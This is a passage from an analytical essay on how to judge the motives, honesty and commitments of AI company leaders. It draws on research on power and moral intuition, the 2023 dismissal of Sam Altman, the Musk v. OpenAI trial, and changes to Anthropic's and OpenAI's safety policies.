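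Vaughan also warns that hindsight makes the signs of danger look clearer than they were. At the time, many were weak, mixed with reassuring evidence or so familiar that they no longer seemed to be warnings. The people involved therefore deserve less blame than if they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. But a leader's job includes noticing that the limit of acceptable damage keeps moving, so a decision can still fall below the minimum standard when nobody meant harm.

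## Motives and how far they can be known

Motive is a separate criterion from the quality of a decision. Good intentions did not excuse the decision to launch Challenger. Conversely, a trustee who studies the market thoroughly, then has a child's trust fund buy a relative's house at an inflated price, has been disloyal, and the careful research does not excuse it.

Motives include a leader's final aims, meaning what they want for its own sake, such as curing diseases or being remembered. Money or power can be a final aim too, but it is often a means, because almost any large project goes better with more of both. Another part of motive is readiness to give up an advantage, which shows only when protecting safety or other people's interests would mean losing some of that money or power. The chief executive with the worrying safety report might sincerely want to cure cancer, badly want to beat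 the competitor, and be either willing or unwilling to lose a month's lead. Wanting to cure cancer doesn't settle whether they would accept the delay, because a company that falls behind may never cure anything, which is a reason to release early.

### Why pure motives are too much to ask

Most people act from several motives at once. A surgeon may want to save the patient, earn a good salary and impress colleagues, and the patient has no reason to mind unless the wish to impress leads to a riskier technique. Requiring pure motives would mean applying the perfect standard again. Every successful release makes an AI company's owners richer, so every such release would fail that standard, even the right ones. Leaders would also learn to describe ordinary ambition as self-sacrifice.

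A fairer test is whether the personal motive changed the decision. Suppose the chief executive owns shares and releases the system after outside testers find it safe. If a sensible person without shares would have done the same on the same evidence, owning the shares did no harm. But if the chief executive would have waited if the share price hadn't mattered to them, private gain determined how much danger other people faced. The minimum standard for motive is that a leader may profit from a decision but may not expose others to serious danger for the sake of that profit. A good leader also reduces the temptation, for instance by giving the release decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on it.

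Nobody can rerun a decision to see what the leader would have chosen without owning shares, and the leader may not know either. Few executives think they are taking a risk to gain power. They are more likely to think that the company must stay ahead to keep AI safe. That may be true, but someone who wanted power would also find it easy to believe.

### Why motives matter and why people misread them

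The case for weighing motives anyway is that they help predict what a leader will do when nobody is watching and no rule applies. No law specifies which follow-up questions the chief executive should ask the safety team, which testers to hire or how much doubt to leave in the summary for the board. A leader who cares about the hospital's patients will look for problems, while one who cares only about the launch can meet every formal requirement without finding any. Under close supervision, the two might behave identically for years. The difference between them will matter most if one company gets far ahead of the others, because fewer outsiders will then be able to understand or check its work.

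Motives, however, are hidden, and the people who most want power have the most to gain from appearing not to want it. Observers also misread motives predictably. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about a company chairman. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. Of the people who read this version, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The second version replaced "harm" with "help", and only 23 per cent of its readers said that he helped the environment intentionally.

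Knobe tried a military version on 42 more people. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends soldiers there, knowing that the order will move them into enemy fire in one version and out of it in the other. In the first version, 77 per cent said the lieutenant intentionally put the soldiers in danger, while in the second, 30 per cent said he intentionally took them out of it. Across both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 points of blame for the harm and 1.4 points of praise for the help, on scales from 0 to 6. A later replication of the chairman's story with nearly 8,000 people found a slightly larger gap.

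The chairman's attitude is the same in both versions, so people were partly inferring his intention from the result. If the head of an AI company thought only about revenue, and its product helped both doctors and hackers, many people would conclude that the head intended the attacks but not the cures.

Some of the difference in blame and praise is reasonable, because a person usually has to be trying to help to deserve praise for helping, but ignoring a known danger is enough to deserve blame. Critics can therefore assign blame without knowing as much about motives. Whether the chairman wanted the money for himself or for charity makes little difference to the people harmed. His guilt rests on what the vice-president told him and what he did next, both of which could appear in the minutes of a meeting.

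### Rewarding good effects whatever the motive

The Takshashila Institution advises governments to reward companies for good results without judging why they acted. Its four-cell intent-impact matrix treats a company's motive and its effect on society as independent.

| | Good effect on society | Bad effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic motive** | *Constructive pragmatism*: leading AI companies agree to outside safety tests to improve their image | *Strategic containment*: large companies push for rules that only large companies can meet |
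| **Public-interest motive** | *Principled leadership*: companies fund independent research on safety | *Misguided idealism*: a company releases a powerful open model without enough safeguards |

The Takshashila Institution classifies Anthropic under constructive pragmatism because it asked the US Department of Defense to accept rules on military use of its models. The institution infers, without internal company documents, that Anthropic was also protecting its brand. It recommends rewarding such behaviour with contract advantages, tax breaks for safety research and public awards. It argues that companies respond to incentives and can move in stages from using safety talk as advertising to supporting rules that bind the whole industry.

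This is good advice for judging a single act by a company. An outside test finds the same faults whether the company agreed to it out of conscience or vanity, and a government that waited for companies to have pure motives would get fewer tests. The advice also protects the public from charming people with noble aims, because misguided idealism still counts as a failure.

A matrix that sorts acts by their consequences works less well for judging leaders. Governments often have to respond before they know an act's effects, and judging by results invites outcome bias unless the matrix's users substitute the effects that people could reasonably have expected. Companies can also do only the safety work that earns a reward and neglect the rest. Most importantly, rewarding a past act is different from trusting someone with future power. An executive who accepts outside testing for the company's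 image has a reason to stop when the public loses interest, unlike one who wants to find the faults. A government can give both companies the same tax break and still have good grounds to let only the second run a dangerous project with little supervision.

### Watching what a leader gives up

Simeon Campos, who founded the AI safety organisation SaferAI, has proposed a way to judge the heads of AI laboratories that requires less guessing about their final aims. Campos thinks those aims matter mainly if one leader wins the race to advanced AI and has no competitors left. To Campos, even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and a frequent target of safety advocates, seems to have mostly good values for that situation, given Altman's work on fusion energy and basic income. Until someone wins, Campos argues, the most important trait in a leader is willingness to pass up a chance to gain power for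 the sake of something else, such as safety or sharing the benefits.

The argument depends on the claim that at every stage of the race, and especially near the end, a leader can gain a great deal of power by giving up some safety or outside control. Good final aims offer little protection, because the leader can always plan to act on them after winning. Campos adds that many leaders who are sympathetic to safety, including Altman, support safety work that doesn't reduce their power. Such work may be valuable, but it is weak evidence of what they will do when safety and power conflict. Campos agreed with another commenter that good judgement also matters, including how honestly a leader responds to new evidence.

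This is a better test than sincerity, but it has gaps. Campos sets final aims aside until somebody wins, but by then nobody may be able to act if those aims are judged to be bad. A leader might also refuse to give up power because the likely alternative is a more reckless rival, and that defence needs separate treatment. Finally, the test favours leaders who have had a chance to refuse a dangerous advantage, since a newcomer who has never been offered one has no record either way.

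Costly acts are better evidence than promises because people who don't mean them are less likely to perform them. Suppose that 95 per cent of leaders who would give up power for safety say publicly that safety comes first, and so do 90 per cent of those who would not. A critic who starts undecided should move only from 50 to 51 per cent on hearing such a statement. Now suppose a large customer offers a contract with no safety conditions. If 40 per cent of the willing leaders would turn it down, but only 10 per cent of the unwilling ones, a refusal should take the critic to

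0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 80 per cent.

If the leader accepts the contract, the probability falls to 40 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why one expensive refusal can be stronger evidence of a leader's motives than years of speeches.

A sacrifice has to be real to count as evidence of good motives, and critics should compare it with what the leader hopes to gain. A billionaire who gives up a salary loses almost nothing, and a company that delays a release because the product isn't ready has not sacrificed anything for safety. A large sacrifice can also serve the leader's interests, since a reputation for selflessness helps someone who wants to be trusted with more power. Limits that a leader accepts in advance are harder to fake when somebody else can enforce them. An executive who gives independent testers the right to stop a release, before anyone knows what they will find,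 gives up an advantage that may be valuable later. Refused advantages are the hardest for outsiders to see, because companies seldom announce the deals they turn down, so boards should record them.

### What power does to motives

Leaders may also change. Heads of companies and governments often behave worse than other people, which could be because power corrupts them or because corrupt people are keener to get it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues separated the two explanations in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* by handing out power at random. They recruited 478 business students in Switzerland, made 162 of them leaders and let each leader decide how much real money to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders could keep a default split, give up a little so that followers got more, or take extra for themselves. Every 5 extra points a leader took reduced the followers'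 total by 6.

Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some also had a further option that tripled both their extra pay and the followers' loss. With one follower and no further option, the estimated chance that a leader would take extra was 39 per cent. It was 61 per cent with three followers, 59 per cent with the further option and 78 per cent with both.

These leaders had more power, but they also had a further option that offered a bigger reward for selfishness, and their three followers shared the same total loss, so each lost less. Some leaders may have found it easier to take a little from several people than a lot from one. The result is no less relevant to AI, since the head of a large company has unusually big rewards within reach and can spread a risk thinly over millions of strangers.

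In a second experiment, with 168 leaders, Bendahan and colleagues first asked what a responsible leader should do. Only about 4 per cent of the future leaders chose the selfish option. The leaders then made 15 decisions, and some of them, again picked at random, gained extra followers and later the more lucrative option. Among those who had rejected selfishness beforehand, 46.8 per cent of the less powerful leaders acted on that view throughout the last ten decisions, compared with 19.4 per cent of the more powerful ones. Leaders who scored higher on a questionnaire about honesty started out less selfish, but power still made them more selfish. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with more testosterone.

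A similar paid experiment, *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019), may help explain how this happens. Leaders with power over more followers reasoned less from moral principles, and those with more ways to divide the money were freer to act on self-interest.

Other psychologists have found that power improves some people. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, measured "moral identity", or how important being caring, fair and so on is to someone's sense of self. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, 102 students could each take between 0 and 10 points from a shared pool of 500. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but if the students took too many, nobody could win. Those who had just written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about a time when they felt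 powerful, students with a weak moral identity took 7.5 points and students with a strong one took 5.5.

The researchers also surveyed 173 working adults. Smithsonian Magazine reports that among people with a weak moral identity, assertive people were more likely than passive people to say they had cheated their employer in the past week, while among people with a strong moral identity, assertive people were less likely to say so. The science magazine Nautilus describes a related result, in which feeling powerful led people who keep score in relationships to leave more of the work to a partner and led people who saw themselves as helpful to take on more of it.

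The two sets of findings don't flatly contradict each other, because honesty on a questionnaire and moral identity are different measures. But Bendahan and colleagues object that remembering a moment of power is not the same as having it, and that many earlier experiments had little money at stake. In their second experiment, leaders earned between about $35 and $98 by making decisions that affected other people's pay. That makes their result the better guide to high-stakes decisions, although a laboratory experiment with students can't reproduce a ten-year fight for control of a company. A board should not assume that someone who behaved well with a small team will also behave well when in charge of a dangerous technology. It should agree on limits before the leader's power grows, and reassess the leader each time it does.

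### Screening leaders' personalities

Michael Watkins, a professor of leadership at the Swiss business school IMD, argued after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman in November 2023 that it would be useful to identify people who handle power badly before they get it. *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"* (Watkins, 2023) points to research on chief executives who are narcissistic, manipulative, abusive or overconfident about risk. These traits can help in an ordinary technology company, because a narcissist may attract investors and a manipulator may negotiate well, and if the company fails, the investors lose their money. Watkins thinks AI is closer to a weapon of mass destruction, and the American military assesses the psychological fitness of people who handle such weapons. He would bar leaders found to be making "dark decisions" from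 working at AI companies.

Watkins illustrates such an assessment with a sample questionnaire, which is not a real instrument. It has sections on impulse control, mistrust, empathy, drug and alcohol use, aggression, mood, anxiety and psychosis. Watkins expects the first three to exclude executives with dark personalities. The idea is attractive because a junior officer with access to a nuclear weapon must satisfy trained psychologists, and it seems odd to require no such assessment of an executive whose decisions could endanger as many people.

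However, a test that is right most of the time can still be wrong about most of the people it excludes. Suppose 10 of every 100 candidates are dangerous, and a test identifies 8 of them but wrongly flags 9 of the 90 who are safe. More than half of the 17 people it flags would be safe, and two dangerous candidates would pass. A real test could be less accurate, because an ambitious executive can guess how to answer "I seldom think about the effects of my actions on others". Interviews by psychologists would make lying harder, but even an accurate result might no longer hold after a candidate gains power. In an experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, honest people became more selfish once they had power.

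Some of the sample questions would also exclude the wrong people. One is whether the candidate worries a lot about making mistakes, which is a good quality in someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system. Others are about low mood and panic attacks, so executives would have a reason to avoid treatment. Watkins's own argument also shows how easily an observer can read too much into a personality. He questions Altman's fitness partly because *The New Yorker* quoted Altman telling the founders of one of his companies that he had guns, gold and gas masks in case of disaster. Someone who prepares for disasters might be paranoid or take them unusually seriously.

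Whoever runs the test gains power. A government could use it to remove an executive who criticised its policies, much as Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents as mentally ill, and a board faction could use it against a rival. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also limited, because the military can replace an officer who fails, while founders usually appoint themselves. The American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, takes no such test. A confidential assessment by independent psychologists might reasonably prompt a board to supervise someone more closely. The 8 in 17 chance in the example would even justify refusing a leader more power if the threshold is 20 per cent, but not a public label or a ban from the industry.

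### What company heads say they want and what they stand to gain

Share filings show what the head of an AI company would gain from its success, but not why that person makes a particular decision. Altman is unusual because he holds no direct stake in OpenAI. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told *Vanity Fair* his only exposure is a tiny one through an old investment by the start-up funder Y Combinator. Altman now considers it a mistake to have given up shares worth billions because, although this might be expected to build trust, it had the opposite effect. He called it "this big trust-destroying thing". People who couldn't see a financial motive seem to have suspected a different one.

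When the interviewer suggested power, Altman replied that this "would be closer to true", and spoke of having the most interesting and impactful job in the world and wanting to leave a mark. This account of his own motives is more believable than a denial would have been because it does not flatter him. Altman also said that OpenAI would put its mission before its share price and was ready to grow more slowly than it could. In June 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026), he had argued that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a few companies or governments. That aim suits a company that wants to sell AI to everyone, so it is little evidence of what Altman would give up.

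A leader can have a financial interest in a company's decisions without owning its shares. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, reports that OpenAI's plan to list on the stock market will bring closer scrutiny of Altman's many personal investments. If OpenAI does business with a company Altman partly owns, he could profit from the deal. This potential conflict doesn't show that Altman has ever decided anything for private gain.

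Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a very large documented stake. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he and Anthropic's six other founders hold nearly identical shares of the company. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their combined $99 billion, but *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the promise as voluntary and revocable. If Amodei keeps the promise, he will still have about $2.8 billion at that valuation. The pledge is evidence that he doesn't want the money mainly for himself, though it would be stronger if he couldn't withdraw it.

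The pledge also leaves Amodei's power untouched. The founders will keep 50.1 per cent of the votes after Anthropic lists its shares (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the same filing and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to protect its public mission (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). On Campos's test, Altman's lack of shares and Amodei's pledge have the same weakness, because both men gave up money without giving up control. Amodei might reply that control protects safety from impatient shareholders. It may, but a founder who simply wanted to stay in charge would also benefit from it.

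Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes SpaceXAI, has the largest financial interest. His roughly 5 billion SpaceX shares were worth about $700 billion in May 2026, at the valuation Roytburg (2026) used, and about $825 billion a month later (Fortune, 2026). The board has also promised him another billion shares if the company reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and a million people live permanently on Mars. Together with a second award, this could earn him $760 billion (Bloomberg, 2026). The Mars condition fits Musk's long-stated aim, but it does little to restrain any wish for growth, because his existing shares gain value as the company grows, whether or not that condition is met.

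The motives of Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and sold it to Google, are less well documented. DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so it has no share filing of its own to show what he stands to gain. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) describes him as a scientist forced into a race he didn't want and eager to recover his lost glory. It presents Amodei as a man who thinks he is building the equivalent of the atomic bomb and must finish before more reckless people do, and Altman as a brilliant salesman whose purpose is a mystery. VandeHei was summarising the journalist Kevin Roose's interpretation of all three men, so these portraits are second-hand inferences. They may be perceptive, but a board could not fairly act on them. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, has said he wants to give everyone a "personal superintelligence". That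 aim would also be good for business, as would Altman's hope of spreading AI widely.

Musk has come closest to describing the kind of limit that would count as evidence, although he was talking about his car company, Tesla. In 2025 remarks quoted by the news site Teslarati, he said he wanted enough control to keep activist shareholders from ousting him after he had built an army of robots, but not so much that nobody could remove him "if I go crazy". Whether a leader means this depends on whether other people hold enough votes to remove him when they want to.

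## Honesty and kept commitments

A board learns most of what it knows about a chief executive's decisions from the chief executive. It can judge how carefully the executive weighed a safety report only if it sees the report, and it can allow for a conflict of interest only if it knows about the executive's shares. The board therefore depends largely on the leader for evidence about every other criterion, which is the best reason to set a stricter minimum for honesty than for other virtues. Other people can correct a leader's careless mistakes if the leader tells them what went wrong, but not if the leader hides it.

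Even a small doubt about honesty is expensive. Suppose one new system in five is dangerous, and an honest chief executive finds and reports 95 per cent of the dangers. When this executive reports that a system is safe, the chance that it is dangerous is

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2 per cent.

If the board thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the executive hides every danger, the same report leaves about a 3.5 per cent chance of danger. That is nearly three times as high as it would be if the board were certain of the executive's honesty, even though the executive is probably honest. If the board knew that the executive hid every danger, the report would be worthless and the chance would stay at 20 per cent.

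The minimum standard for honesty is stricter than the one for competence, but it doesn't require perfection. It covers what people need to know to judge or stop a high-stakes decision, not flattery or idle boasts. One deliberate lie about something they need to know is a serious failure even if no harm follows, and good results elsewhere don't make up for it. By contrast, a leader can misjudge several launches and still be competent. Honesty is also not enough by itself. An executive who tells the board "I haven't read the safety report and don't intend to" is honest but should not be in charge of the release.

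### Lying, misleading, withholding and changing one's mind

A chief executive who tells the board that the tests were clean, knowing they weren't, is lying. If they say that the system passed 396 of its 400 tests but omit that all four failures involved attacks on hospitals, they are misleading the board with a true statement. If they keep the tests off the agenda, they are withholding information. A chief executive who sincerely promised in March to release nothing with an unresolved warning, but decides in June to release a system despite one, has changed their mind.

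The philosopher Jennifer Saul argued in a 2012 book that misleading people is generally no better than lying to them. Many people think it is less bad, because the listener draws the false conclusion, but Saul's view seems right in a boardroom. The directors could in theory have asked about the four failures, but they had no reason to think the question mattered.

Withholding information is harder to judge because leaders rightly keep some secrets. For example, publishing the method of the hospital attack would help attackers. Whether withholding is wrong depends on who isn't told and whether they need the information to judge or stop the decision. The board needs the full result, a regulator may need it in confidence, and hospitals need enough warning to protect themselves. A candid leader tells each of them what they need to know without waiting to be asked.

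People also say false things that they believe. An executive who wrongly announces that the lawyers have approved the release, without having checked, may not be lying but is careless with the truth, and listeners end up just as badly informed. Critics often can't tell carelessness from lying because they don't know what the executive believed, but they can at least see whether the executive corrected the mistake after discovering it.

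A leader can change their mind honestly, and one who never did would be dangerous. A leader is dishonest if they never meant the original promise, or if they hide a change of mind while other people still rely on that promise.

### Trustworthiness, integrity and hypocrisy

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that deception damages trust more than secrecy. Organisations can publish a lot of information and still mislead people, so a 200-page safety document is not in itself a sign of candour. In a 2013 talk, O'Neill said people should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest. She rejected the common aim of rebuilding trust because more trust is not always better, since people also trust successful fraudsters. To decide whom to trust, people need evidence that someone is honest, competent and reliable in the particular task.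 For example, O'Neill might trust a teacher to teach small children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

Ducheyne and De Fruyt include benevolence in trustworthiness, where O'Neill includes reliability. O'Neill's account is easier to apply to company heads, because outsiders can compare what a leader promised with what the leader did, but can't observe goodwill. Checking for reliability also reveals a fault that checking for lies would miss. Suppose that on Monday a chief executive promises the safety team another month, and on Tuesday promises investors an immediate release, and means each promise when making it. Neither promise is a lie, but the executive will have to break one, and nobody can rely on the executive's word when making plans.

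In *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality* (2019), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, treats integrity as an advanced form of honesty and defines it as "acting in accordance with your stated beliefs". This requires leaders to state the principles that actually guide them rather than ones that merely sound defensible, because their conduct will sooner or later depart from principles they only pretend to hold. For Habryka, integrity is largely skill at predicting one's own actions and telling others the prediction. An executive who knows they will probably approve a release under pressure should say so, or arrange for someone else to decide.

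Habryka also sees a danger in holding people to their word. If critics punish every change of mind, leaders will cling to their principles long after the evidence has turned against them. Leaders can also avoid punishment by promising nothing. For example, an AI company can't be accused of breaking a commitment to stop building more powerful systems if it has never said when it would stop.

In *Ordinary Vices* (1984), the political theorist Judith Shklar feared that people who hate hypocrisy above all would lose sight of cruelty, which she thought the worst of the vices. Hypocrisy is an attractive charge because the accuser only has to show that an opponent's words and deeds don't match, without defending any view of what is right. The opponent can do the same in return, so the two may never discuss who is hurting whom, and this helps people who are openly cruel, because their words match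 their deeds.

The AI companies that promise the most are the easiest to accuse of breaking their word. Critics should therefore consider how much danger a broken promise created, as well as how far the leader fell short of it, and should also examine the danger created by companies that made no promise. Shklar's warning does not cover deceiving a board about a safety test, because that deception denies others the chance to prevent the harm.

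### The dismissal of Sam Altman and the later evidence

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. The board wrote that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job (OpenAI, 2023), but it gave no examples. Outsiders could not tell how serious the charge was, because a lack of candour can mean withholding information, misleading or lying.

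Some of the directors' reasons came out under oath in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports former director Helen Toner's testimony that there was no single cause, but a pattern in Altman's honesty and candour and in his resistance to the directors' oversight. The directors began to act after Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, confided his own concerns. Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about these concerns for about a year before the dismissal.

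More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back. The letter shows how much support he had and helps explain how the board lost control, but it is weak evidence that he had been candid. Most of the staff had not seen what the directors had seen, and many held shares that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed. Ortutay and O'Brien report that Sutskever himself signed, and that he testified he did so to try to save the company from destruction.

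A committee of the new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It criticised the old board for acting hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It concluded that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

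Both sides could claim support from this review. WilmerHale also found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and its reasons. That could mean that Altman had lacked candour, or only that the directors sincerely thought so. The finding that his conduct did not require dismissal does not rule out serious faults, since a board can dismiss a chief executive for conduct much less serious than would oblige it to. Fortune (2024) noted that the summary left out what had caused the loss of trust. OpenAI never published a full report, so outsiders had to rely on a committee that had an interest in ending the controversy.

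In April 2026, *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had spoken to more than a hundred people with close knowledge of Altman. They drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who had worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, both reporters said they had found no smoking gun, but they had found many smaller episodes, some of them trivial. Colleagues remembered Altman claiming to be a table tennis champion and then turning out to be one of the worst players in the office. Altman said the claim was probably a joke. Other people alleged that he had concealed financial interests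 and deceived directors and executives about the safety tests that some products required.

Marantz gives the example of a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to Marantz, Altman publicly supported Anthropic's limits while privately negotiating for the same contract. Altman may well have agreed with the limits, but anyone who heard only his public statement would have formed a false idea of what OpenAI was doing. Altman said afterwards that he had been trying to calm the dispute, and conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy.

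Farrow came away thinking that Altman was not a villain and often believes what he is saying while he says it. Altman told the reporters that he dislikes conflict, has been too much of a people-pleaser, and has changed. If this is right, many of his conflicting assurances were not lies, and he is less to blame for them. They would still count against him on O'Neill's account, because a director cannot rely on an assurance when an investor has been told something different.

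The reporters also spent months investigating lurid claims about Altman's private life and found no evidence for them. Rivals had been spreading the claims, including intermediaries, some of whom Musk had paid, and people across the industry repeated them to Farrow as common knowledge. Wide repetition is therefore weak evidence that an accusation is true, and critics should look for witnesses who saw the conduct themselves.

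Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*, reports sworn video testimony from the trial by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman once told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip OpenAI's internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Asked whether Altman was candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she replied "not always".

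This is the most serious specific allegation, because it concerns a check meant to stop dangerous releases. If Altman knew that the lawyers had not cleared the model, he fell below the minimum on that occasion. But he may have misunderstood them. Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist* describes what appears to be the same episode. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who replied that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. The reply supports Murati's account that the statement was false, but it doesn't show whether Altman knew that.

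Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). This makes her less likely to have invented faults in him. However, Murati, Sutskever and Amodei all went on to found competing companies. Sutskever's evidence also overlaps with Murati's, since he said in an earlier deposition that much of the material in his memo had come from her.

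Altman rejected the accusations when he testified on 12 May 2026. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said. He also complained about Musk, who had wanted control of OpenAI and had suggested that it might pass to his children when he died.

Three people who worked closely with Altman have now testified to problems with his honesty, but nobody who heard both sides has found that he lied. This evidence gives a board good reason to check what Altman tells it against other sources and to hear from the safety team directly. It doesn't justify stating as fact that he is a liar.

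### What the jury decided in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business and had unjustly enriched themselves. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, nine jurors unanimously rejected both claims because he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision was Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's. She agreed with the jurors and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

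The jurors therefore never decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had broken it. They also did not need to consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival business, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains. Altman won without the jury ruling on his honesty. Even a decision on the charitable trust might not have settled that question, because OpenAI's leaders could have broken a trust openly, or kept to its terms while lying to directors about other things.

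The verdict contains one piece of evidence in OpenAI's favour. To find that Musk sued too late, the jurors had to conclude that, more than three years before suing, he knew or should have known about the conduct he complained of. That makes it less likely that OpenAI hid its basic change of direction from him.

William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk did start a for-profit AI company before suing, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had once supported a for-profit arm for OpenAI too. But Shklar worried about exchanges like this. Even if Musk is a hypocrite, OpenAI may have broken its promises, and that wouldn't mean he would have been a safer person to control it. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded that neither side had offered a reassuring story about who should govern AI.

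### When a leader may change a commitment

Some statements that sound like promises are only predictions. A chief executive who says "we expect to publish our models" is describing a plan, but saying "we will not train a more powerful model until we can secure it" invites people to rely on a limit. People do rely on such statements. According to Marantz, Sutskever turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI when it was a nonprofit. He could not get back the years he spent there if OpenAI changed its promise.

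Four questions help separate an honest change from a broken promise. Did the leader announce the change before acting on it? Did new facts explain it, ones the leader could not reasonably have expected when making the promise? Did the leader lose anything by it? Could anyone with the relevant knowledge challenge it before it took effect?

Changing a commitment without announcing it is the failure closest to dishonesty, because other people keep relying on a promise the leader has dropped. Asking whether new facts prompted the change helps identify promises that were kept only while they were easy to keep. A change that hurts the leader needs little further proof of sincerity, whereas one that benefits the leader needs good reasons. Leaders shouldn't be required to lose by a change, though, since some changes that benefit them are right. Habryka suggests that the right to challenge leaders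 should rest with a small group that examines them closely, such as auditors or a nonprofit's board, in a way that a wider audience can see. The general public is too large and too badly informed to follow a complicated reason for a change, and a circle of like-minded friends may not notice that anything is wrong.

**Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.** In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. It has since revised the policy several times. In May 2025, about a week before it first released a model under a stricter security standard, it narrowed that standard so it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The promise to pause had applied regardless of what competitors did, and Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. It now says it would delay development if it led the race and thought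 the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic published both changes, but its reasons for them are less convincing. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. But competition was the obvious threat to the promise from the start. The 2023 policy allowed looser limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe, which implied that ordinary commercial rivalry would not be enough. Anthropic could fairly reply that it had hoped other companies and governments would adopt similar limits, and that they did not.

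The 2026 change also freed Anthropic from a limit that might have seriously hurt its business, although the company took on new duties to publish regular risk reports and seek outside review in some cases. Its board approves revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the people who had relied on the promise had no formal chance to object. Anthropic was open about the change, but the case shows that it may not keep its pledges when doing so would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

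In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would publicly disclose any such change. This weakened the commitment that Saunders had credited OpenAI with making. However, OpenAI announced the exception before using it, so people know not to rely on the commitment if a competitor releases such a system.

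At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all five whose leaders this standard covers, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. By a summit in Paris the following February, each promised to publish a framework setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its systems below that level. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out.

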